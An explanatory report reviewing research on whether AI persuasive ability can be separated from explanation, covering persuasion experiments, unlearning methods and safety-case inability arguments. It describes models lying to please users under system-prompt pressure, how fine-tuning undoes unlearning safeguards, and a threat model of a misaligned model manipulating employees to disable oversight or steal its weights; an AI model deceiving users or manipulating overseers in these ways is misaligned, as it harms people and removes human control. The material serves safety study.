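An AI that presented evidence reduced belief even in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists have thought resist evidence because they serve emotional needs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to what each person had said. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

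*Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people to find out which part produced the effect. The effect persisted through most of the changes, so it can't depend on one particular choice of presentation. Pennycook's explanation, in an MIT Sloan article, is that evidence matters much more than researchers had thought, provided it relates to what the person actually believes. To meet that condition, the AI still needs a user model, because a rebuttal about the melting point of steel is useless to someone whose doubts about 9/11 come from the timing of a news broadcast.

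Not everyone thinks facts are the main explanation. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) compared model-written arguments with comments that had changed someone's mind on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Nearly all the models' arguments included signals of trust, such as the phrase in the paper's title. In 83% of cases, paid readers thought the model's argument was more likely than the human one to change the original poster's view.

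The study shows that models have a manner as well as a stock of facts, and that readers like the manner. It is weaker as an explanation of persuasion, because the readers were predicting whether somebody else would change their mind, and trust was among the rarest features of the human comments that really had changed minds. The three models were also small or old. In the expert study, the cap on the AI's messages lowered its ratings for information much more than its ratings for rapport. The polite phrases may help, but a developer who removed them would probably still have a persuasive model.

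### What a tutor needs to know about a learner

Explaining something well takes more than knowing the facts. Suppose a child works out 52 − 38 and gets 26. A tutor who only knows arithmetic can say that the answer is 14, but a better tutor asks what rule would produce 26 and notices that the child may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. The tutor can test this by setting 71 − 46, which the child would answer with 35 if following that rule, and then use ten-pence and one-penny coins to show why the rule fails.

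The tutor has inferred a belief from the child's behaviour, predicted what the child will do next because of it, and chosen an intervention that should change the belief. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what other people know, believe and want *theory of mind*. A manipulator could use the same three steps on the smoker by inferring that he feels guilty about his daughter, predicting how he will react to a mention of her, and choosing the words accordingly. The tutor, though, is trying to help the child understand subtraction better, while the manipulator is trying to stop the smoker from thinking.

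In some conversations, persuading and explaining even have the same aim. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on people with misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT received the question and the person's answer, with instructions to persuade the person to adopt the consensus of academic economists without fabricating evidence or deceiving anyone. The person was then asked the question again. A teacher would measure a lesson in the same way, so a model that did badly at this task because of a capability limit would be a worse teacher by definition.

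All this suggests that persuasion and explanation are hardest to separate where they rely on theory of mind. But there is little evidence that models persuade this way. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to separate persuasion from theory of mind. A persuader tries to get a target to choose its favourite of three policy proposals, each of which affects three things the target may care about, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development. The target doesn't know four of the nine effects. If it learns two particular effects, it will choose the persuader's favourite, but if it learns all four, it will choose a different proposal. The persuader therefore has to reveal the right effects and keep quiet about others.

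In one version, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other, the persuader had to find out by asking. In the first experiment, the target was a simple computer program that updated its choice rationally and ignored rhetoric. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to ask. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions.

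But when the targets were human, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether the targets played an assigned role or acted on their own values, though its lead was statistically significant only when it could see information about the target. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people effectively without this kind of planning, for example through rhetoric that would have no effect on a rational program. o3 dates from 2025, so a current model might well have learned to ask better questions.

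If this pattern holds, it weakens the case for strategies that make models ignorant about people. A tutor has to find out what a particular learner has misunderstood, whereas a persuader seems to get most of its effect from supplying many relevant claims. Degrading a model's understanding of individuals could therefore ruin it as a tutor while leaving it nearly as persuasive as before. However, even a model that sends everyone the same arguments needs a general idea of what people find relevant and clear, so these experiments are much stronger evidence about user models than about the broader human model that comes from pretraining.

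Theory of mind may not be stored separately from a network's other abilities. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that altering an extremely small set of weights seriously damaged models' performance on theory-of-mind tests, while altering randomly chosen weights did not. But altering the small set also disrupted how the models track word positions and lowered their scores on MMLU, a standard exam that covers many academic subjects. The effect appeared only in models that use one particular method of encoding position.

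This doesn't show that knowledge of minds and knowledge of language are inseparable, because the weights probably didn't store psychological knowledge. The result is a reason to be suspicious whenever a small edit appears to remove a social skill, since the edit may have broken something more basic that the skill depends on. Deliberate attempts to make a model unlearn persuasion face the same difficulty.

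### What an explainer can do without

An adviser can explain anything without lying. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how requiring a model to stay truthful affects its persuasiveness. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Almost all the theories were false.

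Without an instruction to be truthful, the standard model was about equally persuasive for and against conspiracy theories. It raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against one. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation full of invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the model corrected its own false claims. Participants rated the model higher for new information and the quality of its arguments when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one.

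The researchers then told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. In conversations that promoted a theory, the share of clearly false claims dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank by more than half, from 11.9 points to about 4.6. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, which isn't reliably different from its effect without the instruction.

This seems to conflict with the finding that false claims added nothing in political conversations. The difference is probably due to the topics. A model can argue for or against a higher sugar tax without saying anything untrue, so lying gains it little. Very few true facts support the idea of chemical mind control from aircraft, so a model that can't lie soon runs out of arguments. Truthfulness therefore protects well against false conclusions, but much less against one-sided arguments for debatable ones.

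The *Science* study allows a rough estimate for the second case. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the combination of the most persuasive model, instructions and training, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The model made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16%. That is almost 7 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about 1. At 0.3 points per claim, removing all 7 would reduce the effect by about 2 points, to nearly 14. The 0.3 is a correlation, so this shouldn't be taken too literally, but it suggests that a completely honest model would keep most of its power to change political opinions.

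Persuading can differ from explaining even when it is honest, because some of its effect may come from the number of claims rather than from what people learn from them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons in the expert study why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little evidence. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without assessing the claims.

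The third possibility would be closer to manipulation as defined here, since it works through a mental shortcut and gives the listener little chance to scrutinise the reasons. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, faster than a good teacher would present material. Participants also seem to have been poor at scrutinising the claims, since the share that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If much of the AI's advantage over experts comes from overwhelming people, a developer could give it up without making the explanations much worse, by having the adviser make fewer points and check that the smoker has followed them. The people who talked with the slower AI felt they had learned less, which counts against this idea, but nobody tested what either group had retained.

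The table sorts the skills and habits discussed so far by whether an honest explainer needs them.

| Skill or habit | Does explaining need it? | Contribution to persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant facts and stating them clearly | Yes | Probably the largest |
| Working out what this person believes and why | Yes | Apparently small in current models |
| Noticing that someone is upset | Often | Not measured separately |
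| Making false claims | No | Large for false conclusions, small for debatable ones |
| Making more claims than anyone could check | No | Possibly large |
| Choosing replies by their predicted effect on opinion | No | About 2.3 points in freely available models, 0.6 in commercial ones |
| Inventing deadlines or exploiting distress | No | Not measured separately |

Most of the rows marked "no" describe how a model uses its abilities. An adviser that knows the clinic's opening hours can also lie about them. An adviser that can tell the smoker is ashamed, and so speaks to him more gently, can also use that shame to pressure him. Removing the ability to recognise shame would make the adviser clumsy with the people who most need tact, while a rule against exploiting shame would take nothing away from the smoker. So persuasion and explanation are partly separable, but mostly in how a model behaves,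 which is what a use constraint governs.

The exception is training a model, or a predictor that selects its replies, to change opinions as much as possible. Skipping this training is the closest these studies come to a capability limit with no downside, because a developer loses nothing that an honest adviser needs. But other developers can still do it, and in the *Science* study the predictor made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a leading commercial one.

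Truthfulness is also harder to secure than the conspiracy experiment suggests. According to Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai pointed out in a commentary on the election study that models can spread uneven inaccuracies even when explicitly told to remain truthful. In all three countries, the models that advocated right-wing candidates made more false claims. Anyone who wants a model to persuade dishonestly can also leave out the instruction to be truthful. Costello and colleagues present their truthfulness instruction as a proof of concept that wouldn't stop someone determined to misuse a model, although they also found that a newer model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory.

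## Can persuasive ability be removed from a trained model?

The experiments closest to making a language model less persuasive removed something else, such as knowledge of dangerous biology, toxic language or a habit of lying under pressure. Some of these were easier to remove cleanly than others, and persuasion looks more like the harder ones. Restricting what a model receives and sends is easier, and researchers have directly measured how that affects persuasion.

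### Leaving text out of the training data

If developers remove documents about a subject before training a model, the model has nothing about that subject to unlearn later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on biology that could help someone make a weapon, using a fairly harmless stand-in for the most dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one model on an ordinary mixture of text, and others on the same mixture after a filter had removed documents about the dangerous topics.

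The filter started from a list of technical terms that another model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the training documents passed at this first stage because they contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strictest version of the filter removed the rest. A gentler version added a second stage late in training, in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. This cut the share of documents removed in that part of training from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

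The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of dangerous knowledge, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on a small, specialised set of texts. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

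The filtered models could still use information they were given, and they did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer.

The filter worked because dangerous virology has its own vocabulary and makes up a small part of the world's writing. A developer could block "loss aversion" and "anchoring", as Skladany proposes, but the adviser's guilt trip uses words like "daughter", "remember" and "cigarettes", which also appear in harmless posts on almost any family forum. The most persuasive strategy in the political experiments was to offer relevant facts, and no filter can separate those from the text that teaches a model to explain. For example, a leaflet that makes a clear case for varenicline teaches both pharmacology and persuasion.

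O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works well for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can display without precise knowledge. When other groups filtered out toxic and harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. The comparison with persuasion is imperfect, because persuasion is a skill rather than a tendency, but a model can pick up either from almost anywhere in its training data.

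Persuasive ability would also be easier to restore than hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty in restoring that knowledge might be finding good data, since the datasets and tests they drew on cost over $200,000 to make. Someone restoring persuasive ability could start with a folder of fundraising emails, or just paste a sales manual into the model's instructions.

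A filter broad enough to reduce persuasive ability would also make the health adviser worse at recognizing that a man who says "I'm just weak" is ashamed, not reporting a symptom. The adviser could still pressure him by saying that the clinic's last place will be gone at midnight.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts with a finished model and two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples of what the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* contains examples of what the model should still be able to do. Most methods then train the model to minimise a combined loss, a number that is lower the better the model meets both aims:

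$$L = L_F + \alpha L_R$$

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a widely used method, calculates both terms from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The forget term $L_F$ measures how far the activations on the forget set are from a random target, so lowering it turns the model's processing of that text into noise. The retain term $L_R$ measures how far the activations on the retain set have moved from the original model's, so lowering it helps keep the model's processing of other text close to what it was.

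The weight $\alpha$ determines how much a change in $L_R$ counts relative to a change in $L_F$. Suppose a change to the model lowers $L_F$ by 5 and raises $L_R$ by 1. The total falls by 3 if $\alpha = 2$, so training favours the change, but rises by 5 if $\alpha = 10$, so training avoids it. No single value seems to be correct in general. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) used an algorithm to adjust $\alpha$ during training, and the final values for four models of similar size were between 0.41 and 78.

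To make the adviser forget how to manipulate, a developer might put guilt trips and invented deadlines in the forget set and clear medical explanations in the retain set. But writing "She will remember you as the father who chose cigarettes over her" takes much the same understanding as writing a counsellor's "It sounds as though you worry about what your daughter sees." This creates a problem that no value of $\alpha$ removes. If the counsellor's sentence isn't in the retain set, unlearning may damage the model's ability to produce it. If it is, the model has to keep the understanding behind it, and can also use that understanding to produce the manipulative sentence.

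### Why the ability comes back

Much of what looks like unlearning only hides the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that the supposedly removed ability can be recovered after every existing method. Sometimes a cleverly worded prompt or a few examples are enough, and sometimes it takes a little fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can bring the ability back even when nobody intends it to. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, one of the best safeguards available for finished models quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

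Sondej and colleagues suggest that simple unlearning fails to erase dangerous knowledge because it switches off the parts of the network that hold it. Training traces an output back to the parts that produced it and adjusts them, so it can't change parts that are switched off. The knowledge stays in the network and can return if something switches those parts on again.

Their method, MUDMAN, gets around this by training a copy of the model to be good at the forbidden task, which reactivates the dormant parts. They then work out which changes would erase the ability from the copy, and apply those changes to the original. A second component, disruption masking, leaves a weight alone if its change would go in the opposite direction from the change that would help the model on the retain set. A third keeps the changes from shrinking as the process goes on.

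MUDMAN was 40% better at preventing recovery than TAR, the previous leading method, which the researchers had adapted to their setup. Masking accounted for most of the improvement. However, the largest model they tested had only about a billion weights, and the abilities they removed were writing Python code and answering questions about hazardous biology. The paper lists manipulation first among the dangerous skills a model can acquire in pretraining, but the researchers didn't try to remove it.

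Disruption masking might not help much with persuasion, because it relies on finding changes that damage the unwanted ability and leave the wanted ones alone. Where persuading and explaining use the same weights, a change that made the model less persuasive would tend to make it worse at explaining too. The mask would block that change, so the model would still explain well but would probably remain persuasive.

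### Removing a manner of speaking

Persuasion depends partly on knowledge and partly on way of speaking. Atil and colleagues found that removing each one requires a different kind of unlearning. They developed an improved version of RMU to remove dangerous knowledge, but the same approach reduced toxicity by only 2–3% when they tried it on toxic language.

The researchers replaced it with a method designed for toxicity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at several of them they trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separated toxic from harmless text. These directions differed a lot from layer to layer, so removing one wouldn't have been enough. The new forget term penalised any component along the toxic direction at nine layers spread through the network. Toxicity then fell by 6–24%.

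To compare methods, the researchers multiplied a score for forgetting by a score for remaining general knowledge, so 1 is perfect and 0 means complete failure on at least one of the two. The toxicity method raised the combined score slightly for all four models, from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama and by 0.02 or 0.03 for the other three. The knowledge method raised Mistral's score more, from 0.28 to 0.43, but lowered Llama's from 0.29 to zero. The models were all small, with 7 or 8 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

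Toxicity should be an easier target than manipulation. A classifier can recognise an insult from the words on the page, but whether "you've failed twice already" is a guilt trip or the start of a useful point about willpower depends on what follows and on who is listening. If there is no stable direction for manipulation inside the network, this method has nothing to remove. A developer could perhaps find a direction for a particular device such as invented urgency, and the adviser would lose little if it never again told anyone to hurry. (It does sometimes need to tell people to hurry, for instance if they describe chest pain.)

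A recurring story or line of argument is also harder to remove than a fact. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) distinguishes a model that has stopped reproducing a narrative from one that refuses to answer or now produces nonsense, and argues that a test must do more than reword the original question. An adviser that refused to discuss the smoker's family would look safe on a simpler test.

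### Removing the habit of lying under pressure

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied behavior closer to manipulation in two reasoning models with 32 billion weights each, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek's R1. When asked where Concorde was assembled, QwQ correctly answered Filton. But when its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told it to please the user, it agreed with the user's wrong guess, even though it had just stated the right answer in its reasoning.

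Tang and Khanna wanted to remove the link between the pressure and the lie rather than any fact, since an honest model also needs to know about Filton. They asked the model each question twice, once under pressure and once in a neutral setting, and kept the cases where it told the truth in the neutral setting but lied under pressure. This gave them 1,359 examples for R1 and 2,760 for QwQ.

One existing method trains the model to make the false answer less likely, without specifying a replacement. On R1, this left a quarter of answers deceptive. It worked much better on QwQ, but most of the answers that an automatic check still flagged had dropped only the false claim and kept the flattery, such as assurances that the user's intuition was very close to the truth.

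Another method trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives in the neutral setting. This removed nearly all the deception, but it also taught the model to ignore instructions, because the model had written the neutral answers it learned to copy without seeing the operator's instructions. The usual tests of mathematics and general knowledge didn't detect this side effect. QwQ had always obeyed an instruction never to use commas, but after this training it obeyed only 20% of the time. When asked to play a friend who knew about a secret surprise, it often gave it away.

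Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, keeps the honest answer but adds a short passage at the start of the model's reasoning to identify the pressure and reject it. They also put harmless uses of the system prompt into the retain set, including formatting rules, roles to play and secrets to keep. The table shows their results, with QwQ first and R1 second in each cell.

| What the training does | Deceptive answers | Harmless instructions followed | Secrets kept, out of 30 |
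|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 66.6% / 50.4% | 94.2% / 82.4% | 27 / 28 |
| Makes the false answer less likely | 2.5% / 25.0% | 96.6% / 82.6% | 18 / 25 |
| Copies the neutral answer | 0.7% / 2.5% | 74.8% / 54.8% | 2 / 2 |
| PACT | 1.0% / 2.5% | 93.6% / 81.4% | 28 / 25 |

These results are impressive, but each comes from a single training run, and most of the test questions were about agreeing with a user's mistake. Lying in other situations may be harder to remove. On a different set of prompts, in which a persona pressured the model to misstate facts, copying the neutral answer only about halved the rate of lying, from 44% to 21% on one model and from 35% to 18% on the other. The researchers didn't test PACT on these prompts.

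Anyone who has the weights can also undo the training with very little fine-tuning. Ten steps on ten deceptive examples about questions the model hadn't seen in training brought PACT's rate of flagged answers back up to 72% on QwQ and 78% on R1, at least as high as before any unlearning. Tang and Khanna made a model resistant to this particular attack, but the hardened model was even less responsive to its instructions, and 25 examples were enough to break the protection on QwQ.

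PACT belongs with the use constraints, although the paper calls it unlearning. The model can still keep a surprise party secret, so it retains the ability to withhold or mislead, but it is much less likely to do so when someone asks a factual question. The method may do so little damage because it leaves alone the abilities that deception shares with other tasks.

This training would be useful for the adviser. Suppose the clinic instructs it to keep users happy and write in short paragraphs, and the smoker says that his two failed attempts prove he can't quit. The trained adviser should tell him that two failed attempts prove very little, while still writing in short paragraphs. But it would also be slower to believe him when he is right. When QwQ couldn't answer a question by itself, it accepted a correct answer suggested by the user 82% of the time before PACT training and only 30% after.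 Those were trivia questions, but the same reluctance could matter for the adviser, because a patient is often right about his own life.

It isn't clear how to extend the method to the line about the daughter. Tang and Khanna could build their examples automatically because factual questions have true answers, so they could check whether the model had abandoned one. A guilt trip doesn't have to contain anything false, so someone would first have to judge which replies were manipulative.

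### Does it help to withhold personal data?

A developer who can't remove a model's persuasive ability can try to limit the information the model has about its listener. The adviser could start every conversation with no information about the smoker and keep none afterwards. How much this protects him depends on how much more persuasive such information makes a model, and the evidence on that now looks less contradictory than it did.

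*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result in favour of a large effect. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who didn't have it. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily have been chance. The information did not detectably help human opponents.

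The paper originally said that GPT-4 with personal data was also significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it, but that result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) puts the difference in odds at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The data are therefore compatible with personal data having no effect and with it more than doubling the odds. The comparison with human opponents still stands, but it can't show how much of GPT-4's advantage came from the personal data.

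Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the gain from personalisation much more precisely, at 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising in any of their experiments added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compared GPT-4 messages about immigration and schools that were written for everyone with ones tailored to the reader's background and views. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes the benefit of personalisation in that line of work as modest.

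Other experiments do find that personalisation has an effect. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports seven sub-studies in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's personality, politics or moral values changed their attitudes and intentions in advertising, politics and health. According to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that political advertisements matched to the reader's personality were more persuasive, though the effect on any individual was small. Research on this is also limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly tested personalisation.

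Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how much text the model can write. An advertisement has room for one argument, and Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little space, the choice of argument matters, and personal data may help the model choose. In a long conversation full of facts, the model can try many arguments and doesn't have to pick the best one in advance. No experiment here tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a developer who shortened the adviser's messages would make personal data more useful to the adviser, and so would have more reason to withhold that data.

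The experiments varied only what the model knew beforehand, and most of that was demographic. The smoker's remark that he has twice failed to quit through willpower is far more useful to the adviser than his age and employment status.

The averages may also understate how much withholding data protects against manipulation. Someone's education level gives a model little to exploit in an argument about school uniforms, but knowing that a man is estranged from his daughter might matter a great deal in a conversation about his health. For ethical reasons, these studies didn't give a model a list of each person's vulnerabilities and tell it to use them, so a small average gain isn't strong evidence that such information is safe to hand over.

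### What an adviser without a memory would lose

If personal data adds little to a model's persuasiveness, it might also add little to the help the model gives. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. For five days, 992 people talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model remembered nothing from day to day for one group, received summaries of the earlier conversations for another, and received a profile based on a long survey for a third.

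People in all three groups found the model more useful and felt closer to it as the week went on. Personalisation made no detectable difference to either trend. After the first conversation, people with a personalised model were less inclined to take its advice than people whose model had no memory. The researchers suggest that a model which seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. But the model with memory had nothing stored about its users on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have put them off instead.

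The researchers also tested for over-reliance by having people accept or reject the model's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Personalisation didn't lead people to accept more impossible suggestions. People whose model had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, and over the five days they came to reveal personal information at a faster rate. Both findings were exploratory, and the differences were small enough that they may not hold up in another study. If they do, memory would matter mainly because it encourages people to tell the model more over time, and less because of what it lets the model say on a given day.

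On this evidence, taking away the adviser's memory would reduce its usefulness less than one might expect. But the trial gave everyone a new topic each day, so the model had little to follow up, whereas quitting smoking takes months. With a memoryless adviser, a smoker would have to describe his two failed attempts every time, and the adviser wouldn't detect that his cravings always come back on Fridays. He would also have to remember to repeat any health condition that affects which medicine he can take. A reasonable compromise is to store medical facts but not facts about his family, although he may mention both in the same sentence ("I can't take anything that makes me drowsy, I drive my daughter to school").

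### Shorter, slower and less friendly replies

Limits on output have the best evidence behind them. Capping both the length and speed of an AI's replies made it no more persuasive than coached debaters, though slowing the replies might do nothing on its own. Even a tight cap doesn't make a model unpersuasive. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote shorter texts than its human counterparts and was still at least as persuasive.

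The smoker would notice these limits immediately. If he asks how varenicline compares with patches, what the side effects are and whether he can drink while taking it, one 55-word message won't cover all three. At about 90 seconds a message, the full answer could take five minutes. He may be able to wait that long when he isn't craving a cigarette, but during a craving he needs a reply before he goes out and buys a pack.

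A developer might make the adviser colder instead. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language and personality of chatbots that asked for charitable donations. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how much empathy they felt, but had no consistent effect on whether they donated. A colder adviser might therefore lose the man's trust but remain about as persuasive.

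None of this would stop the line about the daughter, which is twelve words long and works just as well after a 90-second wait. Restricting the adviser to replies that clinicians had written in advance would stop it, provided that the clinicians, not a cigarette company, controlled the list. But the adviser could then answer only the questions they had thought of. If the smoker asked whether he might be fine too because his grandfather had smoked forty cigarettes a day and lived to 90, the adviser could not answer unless the clinicians had written a reply to that question.

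## How can anyone tell that a model is a weak persuader?

Suppose a developer has put the health adviser through unlearning and claims that it can't manipulate anyone. A few hundred harmless conversations would be weak evidence for this, because an adviser that had the ability and didn't use it would produce the same transcripts. A cigarette company that got hold of the model would also prompt and train it in ways the developer never tried. So the developer needs evidence about what the adviser could do if someone tried to make it manipulate people.

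### What an inability argument assumes

Companies in six British industries present evidence of safety as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. The simplest kind of case they describe is an *inability argument*, which claims that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. They had catastrophes in mind, but the argument has the same structure for smaller harms. It needs six premises:

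- A red team (people whose job is to think like attackers) has worked out how the system or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
- The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harm, and a system that can't do these tasks couldn't carry out the real strategies either.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
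- The system will go on failing throughout its deployment, despite anything it learns and any changes people make to it.
- The red team is good enough at finding strategies to compete with the users and with the system itself.

The conclusion depends on all six, and for manipulation the link between proxy task and real harm is already uncertain. Nobody can ethically test whether the adviser could talk a frightened man out of treatment, so a tester might check whether it can talk volunteers out of a free dental check-up. If the volunteers all keep their appointments, the adviser may be a poor manipulator, or people with nothing at stake may give it little to exploit. Testing more volunteers wouldn't show which explanation is right.

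Clymer and colleagues expect it to be particularly hard to show that the red team is good enough. Users can combine a model with other software, known as scaffolding, and a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for every task. For example, a red team that hadn't thought of the reply selector in the political persuasion experiments would have underestimated the smaller models. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could argue that improvements in scaffolding will be small, or could watch for them and reassess the model. Reassessment works for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, but it helps much less once other people have copies of the weights, because the developer can't take those back.

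### Why the standard takes 4,603 people

In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) applied the inability argument to manipulation. They worried that a model used inside the company that built it might manipulate employees into switching off oversight or giving it access to its own weights. To test this directly, evaluators put the model in a scenario close to the one it will work in, get it to attempt the manipulation as well as it can, and count how often it succeeds. Unlike many tests of dangerous abilities, this one needs human participants to be realistic. Dassanayake and colleagues also recommend using the performance of human manipulators as a baseline for the model's score. Earlier researchers had tested manipulation in simple settings, but nobody had yet tested attacks in which a model pursues a goal such as disabling oversight.

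As an example of a passing mark, they suggest 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1% on each task. The calculation is the one for a run of conversations without manipulation, with stricter numbers. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance that $n$ participants all resist is $0.999^n$, which must be no more than 0.01:

$$0.999^n \le 0.01 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} = \frac{-4.60517}{-0.0010005} \approx 4602.9$$

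The test therefore needs 4,603 participants, all of whom must resist. If one gives in, the evaluators need about 6,640 in total to support the same claim.

A large AI company could afford many tests of this size. If each conversation lasts 14 minutes, as in the expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 4,603 of them take about 1,070 hours, and paying participants an assumed £12 an hour costs roughly £13,000 per task. Testing an adviser that talks with someone for 15 minutes a day over a month to the same standard would take about 34,500 hours and cost £414,000 per task. The developer would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model enough to put the old result in doubt.

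A bigger difficulty is that the calculation only works for things people would almost never do otherwise, such as handing a chatbot their employer's passwords. People cancel appointments and change their opinions all the time without any help from an AI. Suppose 1 in 100 smokers would cancel a clinic appointment anyway. The adviser can't then achieve a cancellation rate below 0.1%, however inept it is, so the evaluators have to compare its users with a control group and show that the *difference* is below 0.1 percentage points. Even if they observe no difference at all, the margin of error has to be that small:

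$$2.33 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{n}} \le 0.001$$

This gives about 107,000 people in each group. The standard is therefore close to unusable for ordinary persuasion, and an evaluator would have to accept a looser one.

The standard also averages over people. A success rate of 0.1% could mean that everyone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in, or that one person in a thousand gives in every time. Paid online studies probably include few of the people most at risk, such as someone in the middle of a breakdown. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly argues that an attempt that seems to fail can still create doubt and influence vulnerable people whom the testers never considered.

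### Testing for the ingredients instead

An indirect inability argument avoids some of this expense. The argument is that the model lacks something manipulation requires, which evaluators can often check with written tests and no human participants. Dassanayake and colleagues give an initial list of three requirements: situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind. Situational awareness is the model's knowledge of what it is and where it is working, including who in the company has which permissions. Strategic planning is the ability to form a plan with many steps and adapt it when something goes wrong.

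To count as a weak persuader, a model has to score below a set threshold on each relevant ability, such as understanding people or planning. Dassanayake and colleagues want the thresholds low enough to leave a margin, since users may later make the model more capable by giving it new tools or training it further. They also warn that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A model that understands people well but plans badly could still manipulate someone within a single conversation.

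They consider indirect arguments weaker than direct ones, because an indirect argument also assumes that the list covers every way of manipulating someone. The game that Moore and colleagues designed gives a reason to doubt that assumption. In it, o3 failed to draw out what a rational target wanted, but went on to outdo human persuaders when the targets were people. An evaluator who had seen only the failure might have certified o3 as a weak persuader.

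How much a model's underlying abilities matter depends on the kind of manipulation. To get its own weights out of a company, a model would have to know where they are, work out who can reach them and keep up a pretence for weeks, so it would be reassuring if the model really couldn't plan. Telling someone the lie that the clinic's last free place goes at midnight takes almost none of these abilities. A cigarette company could write the lie into the adviser's instructions, and the adviser would only have to repeat it.

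### How a test can miss what a model can do

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the ability a test reveals and the ability the system has or could easily acquire. An inability argument fails if this gap is large, and it can be large in tests of persuasion for several reasons.

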